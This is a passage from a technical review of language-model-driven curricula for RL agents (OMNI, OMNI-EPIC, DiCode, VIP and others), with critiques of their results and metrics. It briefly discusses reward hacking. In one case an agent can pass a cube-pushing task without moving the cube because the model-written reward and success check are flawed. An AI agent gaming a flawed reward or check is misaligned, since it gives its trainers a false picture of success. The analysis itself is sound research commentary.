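Here $\Delta P_m$ is the immediate change in the agent's performance on task $m$, and $w(m)$ is how much that task matters. The second term is the immediate effect on all other tasks, and the third is the effect on what the agent can learn later. Learning progress estimates $\Delta P_m$ in the first term, and OMNI's multiplier of 1 or 0.001 acts much like $w(m)$. Neither covers the other two terms, so OMNI gives a dull task no credit for preparing the agent for a worthwhile one.

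The Craftax method asks the language model a different question. Before training starts, the model estimates how much learning each task $s$ would help with another task $u$, as a number $C(s,u)$ between 0 and 1. The value of a task as preparation is then

$$D(m)=\sum_{t\neq m} w(t)\,\max_{p:\,m\to t}\left[\kappa^{|p|}\prod_{(s,u)\in p} C(s,u)\right]$$

where the sum covers tasks that the agent has not yet solved, $p$ is a chain of tasks leading from $m$ to $t$, $|p|$ is the number of links in the chain, and κ reduces the value of long chains. For example, suppose the model rates the link from 16 to 32 pieces of wood at 0.8 and the link from 32 to 64 at 0.9, and κ is 0.9. Learning to collect 16 pieces then has a value of 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58 of the value of the target itself. The method multiplies this by the agent's recent learning progress, so a useful stepping stone gets practice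 only while the agent is still improving at it.

This experiment did not include OMNI, so it doesn't prove that OMNI's filter would have failed. Its target of 64 pieces of wood also gave the repeats an obvious use, and the results varied a lot among the five runs. When the aim was to learn all 256 tasks, agents learned somewhat faster with the new method than with learning progress, but an ordinary agent ended up at about the same level with either. The advantage lasted only for an agent that could call skills it had already learned as subroutines. That agent reached an average success rate of 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone.

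Whether a repeat is trivial seems to depend on how much harder it is than the original. In Crafter, where the numbers stop at ten, agents learned most repeats with very little direct practice. In Craftax, agents could not learn to collect 64 pieces of wood without the smaller amounts in between, although a person reading the task descriptions would see both cases as just collecting more wood.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber make a broader version of this objection in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026). They accept that OMNI works in practice, but point out that it effectively selects what a human would want to learn next. People and artificial agents learn by different mechanisms and start with different knowledge, so a task that teaches a person something may teach an agent nothing, and vice versa. They also doubt that a language model could tell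 promising tasks from dead ends in areas that people have not explored.

Their alternative is to predict future progress from the learner's own past progress. In a mathematical model where learning means finding shorter and shorter descriptions of some data, they prove that the chance of another improvement falls exponentially with the time since the last one. A curriculum based on this idea would keep a boring-sounding task while the agent was still learning from it. But it needs a record of progress, while a language model can assess a task that nobody has tried yet, which is an advantage when there are too many tasks to try them all.

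### BabyAI and the variation inside each task

Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent receives an instruction in simple English, such as "go to the red ball". Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) designed BabyAI to study how much training an agent needs to follow instructions. Its grammar can generate about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, including long ones that require the agent to do several things in order.

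Of the 1,364 tasks Zhang and colleagues used, agents learned 1 with uniform sampling, 4 with learning progress and 8 with OMNI. The methods ranked in the same order as in Crafter, and OMNI again had a clear relative advantage over learning progress. But 8 tasks are only 0.6% of the list, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the filter would perform with an agent that could learn most of its tasks.

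In BabyAI, the agent's situation depends on both its instruction and its starting state, which includes the layout, the objects in the rooms and the agent's position. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call this combination a mission. (They use "level" for a whole distribution of missions, whereas here it means one concrete situation.) The interestingness judge sees the instruction but not the starting state, which the environment chooses and changes from one attempt to the next. If the judge approves "go to the red ball", BabyAI still generates the rooms at random.

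The starting state can matter as much as the instruction. In the simplest BabyAI exercise, the agent has to reach the only object in an empty room, which it can do without understanding the instruction. If the room also contains other objects, the agent has to work out which one the instruction refers to. The instruction can be "go to the red ball" in both cases, but only the second tests whether the agent is looking for the red ball or for any object. OMNI's filter neither adds nor removes these starting states, because they lie within a single task.

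In Crafter, too, each episode takes place in a newly generated world, and the judge sees only the task's name. Sullivan and colleagues ran into this limitation when they tested curricula on other games. In NetHack, for instance, their curriculum chose among numbered seeds, or starting conditions. A language model can't tell from a number whether a level is interesting, and they saw no obvious way to describe an arbitrary level in words, so they tested OMNI only on Crafter.

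### Letting GPT-4 propose the tasks

A fixed list of tasks is a poor model of open-ended training, since someone has to write it before training starts. In their third experiment, Zhang and colleagues used AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D simulation of household rooms, and had GPT-4 come up with the tasks. The agent trained in a kitchen whose layout never changed.

In each round of this version of OMNI, GPT-4 is given the tasks the agent can do and those it has not managed yet, and is prompted to propose new tasks that would be both learnable and interesting. GPT-4 also writes code to check whether the agent has completed each new task. The new tasks join those from earlier rounds, and learning progress determines how often the agent practises each one. GPT-4 has to predict what the agent could learn, and the agent's results are later used to correct those predictions.

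Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, describe each success check as a fixed sequence of conditions on objects, written in a format that people designed beforehand. For example, a task to chill a sliced apple could require first that the apple is sliced and then that it is in the fridge. The agent receives the task reward only after meeting all the conditions in order.

The agent learned no tasks with uniform sampling, 2 with learning progress and 13 with OMNI. These numbers are harder to compare than those from Crafter, because Zhang and colleagues scored each method only on the tasks it had sampled. A method can therefore do well by choosing tasks that are easier to learn, although that is partly what a good curriculum should do. The result shows that GPT-4 could find tasks this agent was able to learn, which random selection from an enormous space mostly failed to do. It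 doesn't show how useful or varied the resulting skills were.

Bornemann and colleagues later compared OMNI with other methods, including their own, CODE-SHARP. They ran OMNI with Qwen3.5-27B, a newer language model than GPT-4, and measured the agent's success on 98 human-defined household achievements. OMNI's median success rate was 0%, meaning its agent never completed about half or more of the achievements. CODE-SHARP's median was 66.7%. In Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, only CODE-SHARP's agents could reliably make iron tools and mine diamonds.

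The difference can't all be attributed to OMNI's judge. CODE-SHARP also uses a language model to decide whether a proposed skill is new and feasible, but it builds each skill out of earlier ones and rewards the agent for each step it completes. An OMNI agent that completes all but the last step of a task gets no task reward, so it may never learn a long task even if the task was a good choice. The scoring may also have put OMNI at a disadvantage. For each achievement, Bornemann and colleagues told the agent to perform whichever of its own tasks had the most similar name, so the agent could fail because OMNI had never proposed a similar enough task.

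Bornemann and colleagues also object to how much manual work OMNI requires. Someone who knows the environment has to write code that translates between the language model's words and the simulation's objects and events. This also limits the version with unlimited tasks. GPT-4 can keep adding conditions and combining them in new ways, but every task has to take place in the kitchen Zhang and colleagues supplied, and every success check has to fit the format they wrote.

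## Generating new tasks and worlds as code: OMNI-EPIC

In OMNI's household experiment, GPT-4 could propose any number of tasks, but they all had to take place in the kitchen that Zhang and colleagues supplied. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction by having language models write a program for each task. The program builds the world, rewards the agent, ends the attempt and checks whether the agent succeeded. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code". Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both projects, and OMNI-EPIC appeared at ICLR in 2025, a year after OMNI.

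The long-term aim is what Clune calls Darwin completeness, the ability to generate any possible learning environment. Earlier systems fell short because people fixed in advance the type of world and the few things that could change. In an obstacle course, for example, a system might control only the size and type of the obstacles. Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation, so in principle a system that writes Python can create any world a computer can simulate. OMNI-EPIC is not Darwin complete yet, because all its programs run in one physics simulator, PyBullet. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting the models install other simulators or write new ones.

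Darwin completeness would make it harder to choose tasks. It guarantees only that every useful environment is in the space of possible programs, and that space also contains far more environments that are trivial, redundant or impossible. OMNI-EPIC therefore still relies on a language model to judge what is interesting, both when proposing tasks and when checking them.

### One task from proposal to archive

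The agent in most of the experiments is a simulated R2D2, the robot from *Star Wars*. It receives small camera images and readings from its joints, and has six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn clockwise, turn counterclockwise and jump. It can push objects but can't pick them up.

The task archive starts with three descriptions: cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, climb some stairs, and kick a ball into a goal. OMNI-EPIC then repeats the following steps:

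1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves similar ones, five that agents have learned and five that they have failed to learn.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads these examples and describes a new task in words.
3. Claude 3 Opus turns the description into Python code. If the code produces an error, the model gets the error message and tries to repair the program, up to five times. If the program still doesn't run, the system drops the task.
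4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If it isn't, the system drops it.
5. An agent trains on the task for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. The training method is DreamerV3, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm.
6. A success check decides whether the agent completed the task. If so, the task enters the archive as learned. If not, GPT-4o revises the program once and an agent tries again. After another failure, the task enters the archive as failed.

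To find similar tasks, the system computes a text embedding of each task's description and code. The similarity of two tasks with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Faldor and colleagues chose similar examples over varied ones so that the model would use earlier tasks as stepping stones. The examples cover only a small part of the archive, because the whole archive would not fit in the model's input. The check in step 4 is there partly because a model that sees only ten tasks may repeat one it was not shown. Faldor and colleagues compare the process to research, in which someone gets an idea from a handful of papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

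The bridge tasks show how this works. In the starting task, the two platforms are 50 metres apart and the bridge between them has gaps of two metres. Claude 3 Opus then proposed a shorter bridge without gaps, whose five segments move up and down. The program sets the height of segment $i$ at time $t$ to

$$z_i(t)=z_0+A\sin\left(\frac{2\pi\,(t+i\varphi)}{T}\right)$$

where $A$ is 1 metre, $T$ is 2 seconds and $\varphi$ is 0.4 seconds, so that a wave travels along the bridge. Agents learned to cross both bridges. The model later combined them into a bridge with six moving segments and a gap of one metre between each pair. Training on this task began with the policy that had learned to cross the moving segments, and the agent succeeded again.

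Zhang and colleagues treated compound tasks as redundant in Crafter, but here the combination is a useful next step. Jumping a gap between two moving segments takes timing that neither earlier bridge required.

### A low bar for interest

GPT-4o's check in step 4 is lenient. According to its prompt, a new task is interesting if it meets any one of five conditions:

- it is novel compared with the old tasks
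- it is creative or surprising
- it is fun or engaging to watch
- it is useful according to humans
- it is not too easy for the robot, given its current skills

Almost any working task of moderate difficulty would meet at least one of these. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-4o rejected only 1 of 23 tasks. A model with similar instructions had proposed the tasks, so few of them may have been boring.

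This judge, GPT-4o, receives the whole program, including the lines that place objects at the start of each attempt, whereas OMNI's judge received only short descriptions such as "collect 5 wood". GPT-4o could therefore detect that a ball always starts in the same place, although the prompt has no instruction to check for this.

### Rewards and success checks by the same author

Each program contains both a reward function and a success check. The reward has to guide learning, so it usually has several parts. On the bridge with gaps and moving segments, the reward at each step is

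$$r=b+\frac{d_{\text{before}}-d_{\text{after}}}{\Delta t}$$

where $b$ is 1 if the robot is above the level of the platforms' surface and −1 if it is not, $d$ is its distance from the end platform before and after the step, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The success check only has to answer yes or no. Faldor and colleagues argue that it is less vulnerable to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, because the agent doesn't train on the check. They had also tried giving a vision-language model snapshots of the robot's behaviour, but its verdicts were not accurate enough.

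A separate success check catches mistakes in the reward only if it doesn't contain the same mistakes. In OMNI-EPIC, one model writes both from the same description. In one task from the detailed run, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone, but both the reward and the success check use the robot's distance from the zone where they should use the cube's. The agent can pass by driving to the zone without the cube, and part of its reward encourages this. This is not goal misgeneralization, because the reward itself is partly wrong.

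Several other programs from the same run also differ from their descriptions:

| Task, as described | What the program accepts as success |
|---|---|
| Cross a bridge with gaps and moving segments to reach the end platform | The robot comes within 0.25 metres of the platform's centre |
| Survive for 60 seconds without being hit by a ball | The robot survives for 16 seconds |
| Push a cube into a target zone | The robot comes within 3 metres of the zone's centre, wherever the cube is |
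| Push a box against a wall, climb onto it and jump onto the wall | The robot touches the wall |

The bridge check is stricter than its description because the program uses the platform's thickness where it should apparently use the length. The other three checks are looser than their descriptions. All these programs ran without errors, so the repair loop did not change them. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

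Faldor and colleagues tested the success checks by showing 50 people videos of the robot along with the task descriptions. People's verdicts on whether the robot had succeeded agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds if most of the videos showed successes. Suppose that the checks and the people each counted 73% of the attempts as successes, which is the share of trained tasks that passed in the detailed run. Random verdicts at that rate would agree about 61% of the time:

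$$0.73^2+0.27^2\approx 0.61$$

Faldor and colleagues don't report whether the checks were more often too strict or too lenient. An error in either direction affects later training. If the system wrongly marks a task as learned, the task becomes an example of what agents can do, and its policy may become the starting point for another task. The study asked participants only about success, not about whether the tasks were interesting.

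### Two hundred tasks without training

Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 iterations to see what tasks it would propose over a longer run, assuming that an agent would learn every task rather than training any. The starting tasks had no moving machinery, but many of the new ones had moving platforms, levers, buttons and obstacles. In a plot of the tasks by similarity, one region contained variations on kicking a ball into a goal, which gradually changed into versions with moving targets. Other regions contained delivery tasks and routes across difficult terrain.

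Some of the tasks are elaborate. On a construction site, the robot must sort 15 bricks, metal scraps and planks into bins while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. In a restaurant, it must set and clear tables as customers come and go. Faldor and colleagues couldn't find the same environments online, though they can't rule out that the models had seen similar ones in training.

The run also produced groups of closely related tasks. In one group, the robot always has to find something and bring it back, but the number of objects, the time limit and the setting vary. The search may be outdoors, in connected rooms or on two levels joined by a ramp. Varying the number of objects is close to what OMNI's filter removed, but these tasks differ in several ways at once. Faldor and colleagues suggest that such variety could make agents more robust.

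The assumption that agents would learn everything is unrealistic. Of the 14 tasks from this run that the paper describes in full, at least four require the robot to pick up or carry things, which it can't do. The prompt for proposing tasks rules out such tasks. In a real run, an agent would fail them and the archive would record the failure. In this run, each impossible task that passed the interest check counted as learned and could serve as an example for others.

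The program for the construction site deals with the problem by redefining "picked up" and "placed in a bin". Debris counts as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed in a bin once the debris touches a solid block that represents the bin. An agent might be able to learn this version of the task, but it would be learning to push debris into blocks.

The long run is therefore evidence of what language models propose when nothing corrects them. They produced a wide range of tasks, but the run can't show how many would have been useful for training.

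### Five short runs with training

Faldor and colleagues then ran the full system five times with real training. All five runs began with the same three tasks but diverged noticeably. In the run they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting.

Failures influenced later proposals. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving bridge, the next platform tasks involved only crossing, without a box. After another agent failed to get through a field of rocks and trees, the system produced an easier version. Faldor and colleagues say this version has fewer obstacles, but the code reduces the number only from ten to nine. The new program also arranges the obstacles in a regular grid and no longer ends the attempt when the agent hits one, and these changes probably mattered more.

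Changes of this kind can also introduce mistakes. Two tasks in the run involve kicking a ball into a goal that moves from side to side, and they differ mainly in the rule for ending an attempt. The later version should end the attempt if the ball goes out of bounds. The field extends 500 metres in every direction from the centre, but the program treats the centre line as an edge. The ball starts on that line, so the attempt ends as soon as the ball drifts to the wrong side.

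On 25 tasks with five repetitions, agents that started from an earlier policy learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, while agents that started from scratch learned 36.8%. The 95% confidence intervals, 42.1–69.5% and 31.6–53.7%, overlap. As the runs went on, the share of tasks learned fell in both groups and the gap between them widened. Faldor and colleagues take these trends as a sign that the tasks were getting harder and that agents were building on earlier skills. Both groups trained for the same number of steps on each new task, but agents that inherited a policy also benefited from the training that went into it.

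They also changed the information available to the model that proposes tasks:

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system, in the detailed run | 16 |
| Examples from the archive chosen at random instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No examples of failed tasks | 7 |
| No mention of what the agent can learn | 0 |

The paper shows only one run of each altered version, and the five runs of the full system differed from one another, so the exact numbers mean little. Without examples of failures, the model kept proposing tasks like those that agents had failed to learn, which is a plausible result of removing that information.

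The zero in the last row has more than one possible cause. The new prompt left out the instruction to choose something learnable, but it also included one to design rich environments with many different objects and terrains, which would make tasks harder in any case. Still, the result fits the idea behind OMNI that a system looking only for interesting tasks will propose many that are too difficult.

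OMNI-EPIC has no numerical measure of learnability like OMNI's learning-progress score. The language model must estimate what an agent can learn, using the descriptions and code of up to ten earlier tasks. Faldor and colleagues mention choosing environments by learning progress as a possible extension.

### What the archive and the judge contribute

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions, one without the task archive and one without the interestingness judge. For the second, they removed the request for interesting tasks from the proposal prompt and skipped GPT-4o's check. They call this version "learning progress only", although it relies on the same guesses about learnability as the full system.

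The OMNI-EPIC paper uses two measures. The simpler one, cell coverage, measures how varied the tasks are. It reduces the embeddings of each task's description and code to two dimensions, keeping the directions in which the tasks differ most. It then divides the resulting map into a grid, for example with 50 divisions on each side, and counts the squares that contain at least one task, so a system that keeps proposing similar tasks gets a low count.

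In long runs without training, the full system filled more squares than either reduced version at all five grid sizes. Faldor and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05, Mann–Whitney U test), but they ran each version only three times. Even if every run of the full system beat every run of a reduced version, the exact one-sided p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05, so the reported values below 0.05 presumably come from an approximate form of the test. In the shorter runs with training, the differences were in the same direction but not always significant.

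Cell coverage is a distance measure, like the novelty score that failed in Lehman and Stanley's open maze. It is less risky here because OMNI-EPIC doesn't choose tasks to raise it. But it measures differences in text and code, which may not match differences in what an agent learns. It also barely registers variation within a task. A program that moves the ball before each attempt may differ by only a line or two from one that doesn't, so the two would probably fall in the same cell.

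The other measure builds on ANNECS, the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", which comes from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. An environment counts towards ANNECS if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent when the system creates it, and if the system eventually solves it. Faldor and colleagues add a third condition, that a language model finds the task interesting compared with those already solved, and call the result ANNECS-OMNI. After $n$ tasks, it equals

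$$\text{ANNECS-OMNI}(n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,s_i\,m_i$$

where $d_i$, $s_i$ and $m_i$ are each 1 if task $i$ has a suitable difficulty, gets solved and is interesting according to the model, and 0 otherwise. Leaving out $m_i$ gives ordinary ANNECS.

The full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions over five runs each, and its score was still rising when the runs ended. Faldor and colleagues call this a "new high watermark" for open-ended algorithms. Each run covers only about 25 tasks, so the results can't show whether the system would eventually stop producing novel tasks.

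The third condition also makes the measure circular. OMNI-EPIC prompts a language model for interesting tasks, uses another to remove boring ones, and then scores higher when a language model judges the rest interesting. ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical for the full system because the model judged every learned task interesting. This is what one would expect from applying nearly the same test twice, though Faldor and colleagues present it as a good result. If language models make the same mistakes about what is interesting, the score will still be high.

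Ordinary ANNECS avoids this problem, and the full system also beat both reduced versions on that measure. The judge therefore seems to have increased the number of suitable tasks that agents learned, whether or not its choices were interesting. This is better evidence for the judge than the ANNECS-OMNI result, but it still depends on the success checks, which people often disagreed with.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of asking Claude 3 Opus for interesting tasks from the effect of having GPT-4o reject uninteresting ones. GPT-4o rejected so few tasks in the detailed run that most of the benefit may come from the request to Claude 3 Opus.

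### One policy per task, often with one level

OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist policy for each task instead of a single agent that improves at all of them. Each policy starts as a copy of the policy for the most similar task already learned. The detailed run produced separate policies for its 16 learned tasks, and none of them has to retain the ability to do the others. Faldor and colleagues say they provide no evidence of generalization across tasks. They expect a single agent could train on all the environments, as AdA did on its own large set of tasks, but they lacked the computing resources to try.

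For a specialist, the variety of the archive matters only through the policies it inherits. Most of what could teach it which goal to pursue, rather than a proxy goal, has to come from variation within its own task. That depends largely on each program's reset function, which sets up the world before every attempt. The paper prints the code for 21 environments from the detailed run:

| Source of variation | Environments |
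|---|---|
| The reset function places objects at random | 4 |
| Positions are fixed at the start, but random events happen during the attempt | 2 |
| The program makes random choices only once, when it first builds the world | 2 |
| Nothing in the program is random | 13 |

In the four environments with random placement, the reset function moves a ball in one, a tower of blocks in another, and a cube and its target zone in the other two. The two cube tasks are nearly identical, and one of them has the faulty success check. In the ball task, the ball starts up to two metres to either side, but the goal stays in the same place. The random events are balls flying at the robot and logs rolling towards it. The two obstacle courses make random choices only once, so their rocks and trees stay in the same place between attempts unless the training software rebuilds the world.

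Both moving bridges are among the 13 environments with no randomness. Before every attempt, the reset function puts the robot in the same position and sets the clock to zero, so the segments always move in the same way. An agent could learn the timing of one bridge without learning to watch the segments. The success check would not detect this, because it tests the agent on the same bridge.

Faldor and colleagues describe the different colours in their environments as a form of domain randomization, since an agent trained with one set of colours may fail with another. Standard domain randomization would change the colours throughout training on the same task. In the printed programs, however, each environment keeps the same colours across attempts, so a specialist sees new colours only when it inherits a policy and moves on to a new task.

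The models can write programs with random placement, and sometimes propose it themselves. At least four of the 14 full descriptions from the long run include random starting positions. The prompts may explain why random placement is not more common. Faldor and colleagues tell the model that proposes tasks to be specific about where objects are relative to the robot, and don't tell either model to vary those positions. One example program, in which the robot crosses lava on a boat, does move the boat and the target zone before each attempt. A different prompt might therefore produce much more variation within each task, as in Mitsides and colleagues' Craftax programs, which generate a new layout every time.

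## Adjusting proposed tasks to what the agent can do

OMNI-EPIC's archive records only whether an agent learned each task, so its language model can't tell a near success from a complete failure. Several systems from 2026 give the model more information, such as success rates for individual skills, counts of different kinds of mistakes, or video of the agent. The model uses this feedback to choose or design the next task, the agent trains on it, and the new results go back to the model.

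OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use language models to find tasks that people would find interesting, while the newer systems mostly use them to find tasks that would help the particular agent being trained.

### Designing a task from a performance profile

DiCode, the system in *Dreaming in Code*, prepares an agent for one fixed game, Craftax. Mitsides and colleagues have a language model, Qwen3-235B, write modified versions of the game for the agent to practise on. They call each program a level, but because its layout varies, it is a task in the terminology used here. Starting from four hand-written tasks, DiCode repeats these steps:

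1. It picks an earlier task, the parent, to build on. The agent must succeed at the parent at least half the time, and at any task already derived from it less than a quarter of the time. Among the parents that qualify, the chance of selection is proportional to $p(1-p)$.
2. The language model reads the parent's description and two performance profiles, one for the parent and one for the full game, and describes a new task.
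3. The model turns the description into Python code.
4. The agent tries out the program briefly, and the system drops any program that crashes. About 60% survive.

The first step favours tasks that the agent has only just begun to manage. A task with a 50% success rate is more than five times as likely to become the parent as one with a 95% success rate (0.25 against 0.0475).

A performance profile is a short list of success rates. In one example, the agent collects wood in 100% of its attempts, places a crafting table in 85.5%, makes a wooden pickaxe in 45% and eats a cow in 12%. So the agent often gets stuck between placing the table and making the pickaxe, which the success rate for the whole task would not show.

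The code can change the agent's starting equipment, the map, the creatures on it and twelve rules of the game, such as how much damage monsters do. The goal is always some combination of Craftax's 67 built-in achievements. The game records when the agent earns one, so the model doesn't write its own success checks, which caused serious mistakes in OMNI-EPIC.

In every round of training, 20% of practice is on the full game. This keeps the agent from specializing in the modified versions and supplies the full-game profile for the next round. When new tasks arrive, they get 53% of practice and older tasks get the remaining 27%.

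In one generated task, the agent has to make iron armour and go down to the dungeon. It starts with a stone pickaxe and all the iron and coal it needs, and a crafting table and furnace are already in place. Once the agent did well at this, the model wrote a harder version with more monsters. The agent now starts with some wood and stone and a worse pickaxe, and it has to find the iron and coal and build the table and furnace itself.

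Mitsides and colleagues say that the model developed such teaching strategies spontaneously, but their prompt lists adjusting the help a task provides as one of the changes to consider. They also instructed the model to make only one main change at a time, but it made several in this revision.

### How much the feedback contributes

Mitsides and colleagues compared DiCode with four other methods. They trained agents for two billion steps, with eight random seeds per method, and tested them in 1,024 new Craftax worlds. DiCode's agents scored an average of 48.55 points, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. Craftax's achievements are worth 226 points in total, so both methods' agents earned only about a fifth of them.

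The gap was wider on some of the harder achievements. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of their attempts, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and reached the Gnomish Mines, two floors down, in 32% of attempts, compared with 9%. They defeated gnome warriors in 15% of attempts, which agents trained with the other methods never did.

The best alternative was ordinary training on random worlds, with no curriculum. The other three methods control only which random terrain the agent practises on. They can't give it a sword or start it deeper in the game, so the experiment mainly tests whether it helps to redesign the game. The baselines did not include OMNI-EPIC or any other system with an interestingness judge, so it is still unknown whether asking what will help an agent works better than asking what is interesting.

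All the methods used the same number of game steps, but DiCode needed more computation. It took about 32 hours on hardware where ordinary training took 9, and the language model ran on four additional GPUs.

Mitsides and colleagues also tested altered versions of DiCode, with five seeds each:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parent chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
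| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Model chooses goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| No feedback about the agent and no parent task | 41.12 |
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 41.59 |

When the model could only choose goals, DiCode kept less than a fifth of its advantage over ordinary training. OMNI's filter has the same restriction, since it selects tasks in worlds it can't change. Even if a curriculum often sets the goal of defeating a gnome, an agent that almost never reaches the gnomes gets almost no practice at it. One of DiCode's tasks solves this by starting the agent one floor above the gnomes, equipped for a fight.

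Without feedback or the parent task, the language model's tasks were no better than having no curriculum. The model could neither see how the agent was doing nor build on earlier tasks, and the result doesn't show how much each omission mattered.

Choosing parents at random lowered the average by only about two points, but it nearly eliminated the late-game skills. Success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. The model still had the performance profiles, so detailed feedback was not enough when the starting point was poor.

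The agent's average success rate on its training tasks stayed close to 50% throughout training. Mitsides and colleagues credit the language model with keeping the tasks at the right difficulty. But DiCode also replays old tasks according to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task. This favours tasks with success rates near 50%, so the replay rule probably explains some of the result.

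### Predicting which tasks help others

DiCode's language model has to guess how a new task will affect later learning. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, turns such guesses into numbers and works out when a curriculum could do without them. Always practising the task with the most expected learning progress is the best possible choice if three conditions hold:

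- All tasks are equally important.
- Practising one task has no immediate effect on performance at the others.
- Practising a task does not change how much the agent can learn later.

The last two conditions are unrealistic. The agent usually uses one neural network for every task, so training on one changes its behaviour on others. And if no task prepared the agent for another, there would be little reason to have a curriculum. Suppose an hour of practice on task A would raise the agent's success rate on A by 5 percentage points and do nothing else, while an hour on task B would add 3 points on B and 4 on task C. Learning progress is higher on A, although B brings a larger total gain.

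The method's estimates of how much one task helps another, described earlier, address this problem. The language model also estimates when the agent is ready for a task at which it has never succeeded, where learning progress gives no guidance. For each task $m$, the model names a few tasks $s$ that the agent would normally master first, and gives each a weight $E(s,m)$. If $P(s)$ is the agent's current success rate on $s$, its readiness for $m$ is

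$$f(m)=E_0(m)+\sum_{s\neq m}E(s,m)\,P(s)$$

where $E_0(m)$ is the weight the model gives to the possibility that the agent can learn $m$ from scratch, and all the weights for a task add up to 1. For example, suppose that for collecting 64 pieces of wood the model gives a weight of 0.7 to collecting 32 pieces and 0.3 to collecting 16. An agent that succeeds at these 50% and 90% of the time has a readiness of 0.62, even if it has never collected 64. The curriculum reserves a tenth of its practice for tasks chosen with this score.

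The language model makes all its estimates before training, from written descriptions of the tasks, the agent and the training method, so it gets no information about the agent's progress. During training, the formulas combine these estimates with measured success rates. Making the estimates in advance keeps costs low, but a wrong estimate remains in use for the whole run. The estimates also cover only how tasks help one another, so they would not have predicted that the Minecraft agent of Kanitscheider and colleagues would forget how to mine while it practised on the surface.

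The method did best when there was a single target task. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, compared with 2% using learning progress alone, and placed a furnace in 79%, compared with 0%. They also learned to defeat a skeleton sooner, though both methods eventually reached similar success rates. The estimates of which tasks help with others contributed more than the readiness scores. The readiness scores sped up learning on three of the targets but delayed it on the furnace.

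Learning progress was a weak competitor in this test. It weights progress on each task by the task's importance, and only the target task was important here, so the agent practised the other 255 tasks at random. When all 256 tasks were equally important, the method could use progress on each of them, which may explain why the estimates then added little for ordinary agents. About 94% of the tasks these agents achieved with one method were also achieved with the other. Agents that could call learned skills had some success on 41.3% of the tasks with the estimates and 31.6% without them.

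Another test randomly swapped the task names in the model's estimates of which tasks help others. Some of the benefit remained, even though the swap should have made the estimates useless. In the successful runs with the dungeon and the furnace, the scrambled estimates happened to give a high value to a real prerequisite, such as obtaining a wooden pickaxe before placing a furnace. Rough predictions may therefore be enough if they include one or two important steps.

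### Learning from mistakes and from video

A success rate shows how often an agent fails, but not which mistakes it makes. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model in training a breakdown of its mistakes and lets it design its own practice. The model, Qwen3-4B, solves puzzles in which several figures must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. After each round, it receives counts of its illegal moves, collisions and falls on each size of grid. It then sets the mix of grid sizes, the density of holes and the share of puzzles in which one figure has to wait for another. A generator produces 4,000 new puzzles from these settings.

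After training on puzzles with two figures, the model found a valid solution to harder puzzles with three figures 51.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% after training with random settings. The partly trained model also chose better settings than the original model. Chen and colleagues suggest that training made the model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses.

Video can show still more about what agents can do. In VIP (July 2026), Pantè and colleagues train a team of agents to fight simplified StarCraft battles. VIP chooses among 12 maps with ten difficulty settings each and can't design new battles. After each round of training, a small video-language model receives a clip of up to ten seconds, the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks, then picks the next "interesting" task. The prompt defines an interesting task as one that is not too redundant and not too difficult for the agents.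 OMNI uses the same word, but in VIP it has little to do with what appeals to people.

In one clip, the team gains a clear advantage in numbers, then panics and loses to the last enemy. Its win rate is 0%, but the video shows it came close to winning. The model chose to continue with the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

Pantè and colleagues take this as an example of what video adds. But under the prompt's rules, the model must not repeat a task, and must pick an easier setting or another map when the win rate is below 30%. Its most successful choice broke these rules, and it is hard to tell whether the model understood the clip or just failed to follow the prompt. None of the three answers that Pantè and colleagues print mentions anything that happens in a video.

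The comparison with a version that received only text is better evidence. Pantè and colleagues took agents from each curriculum, trained them further on three maps that no curriculum had used, and measured their win rates over five runs:

| Test map | With video | Text only | Random tasks | No curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Marines against 11 Marines | 53% | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 84% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
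| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 76% | 21% | 59% | 16% |

An older method selects tasks by estimating the agent's regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. Two versions of this method never exceeded 4%.

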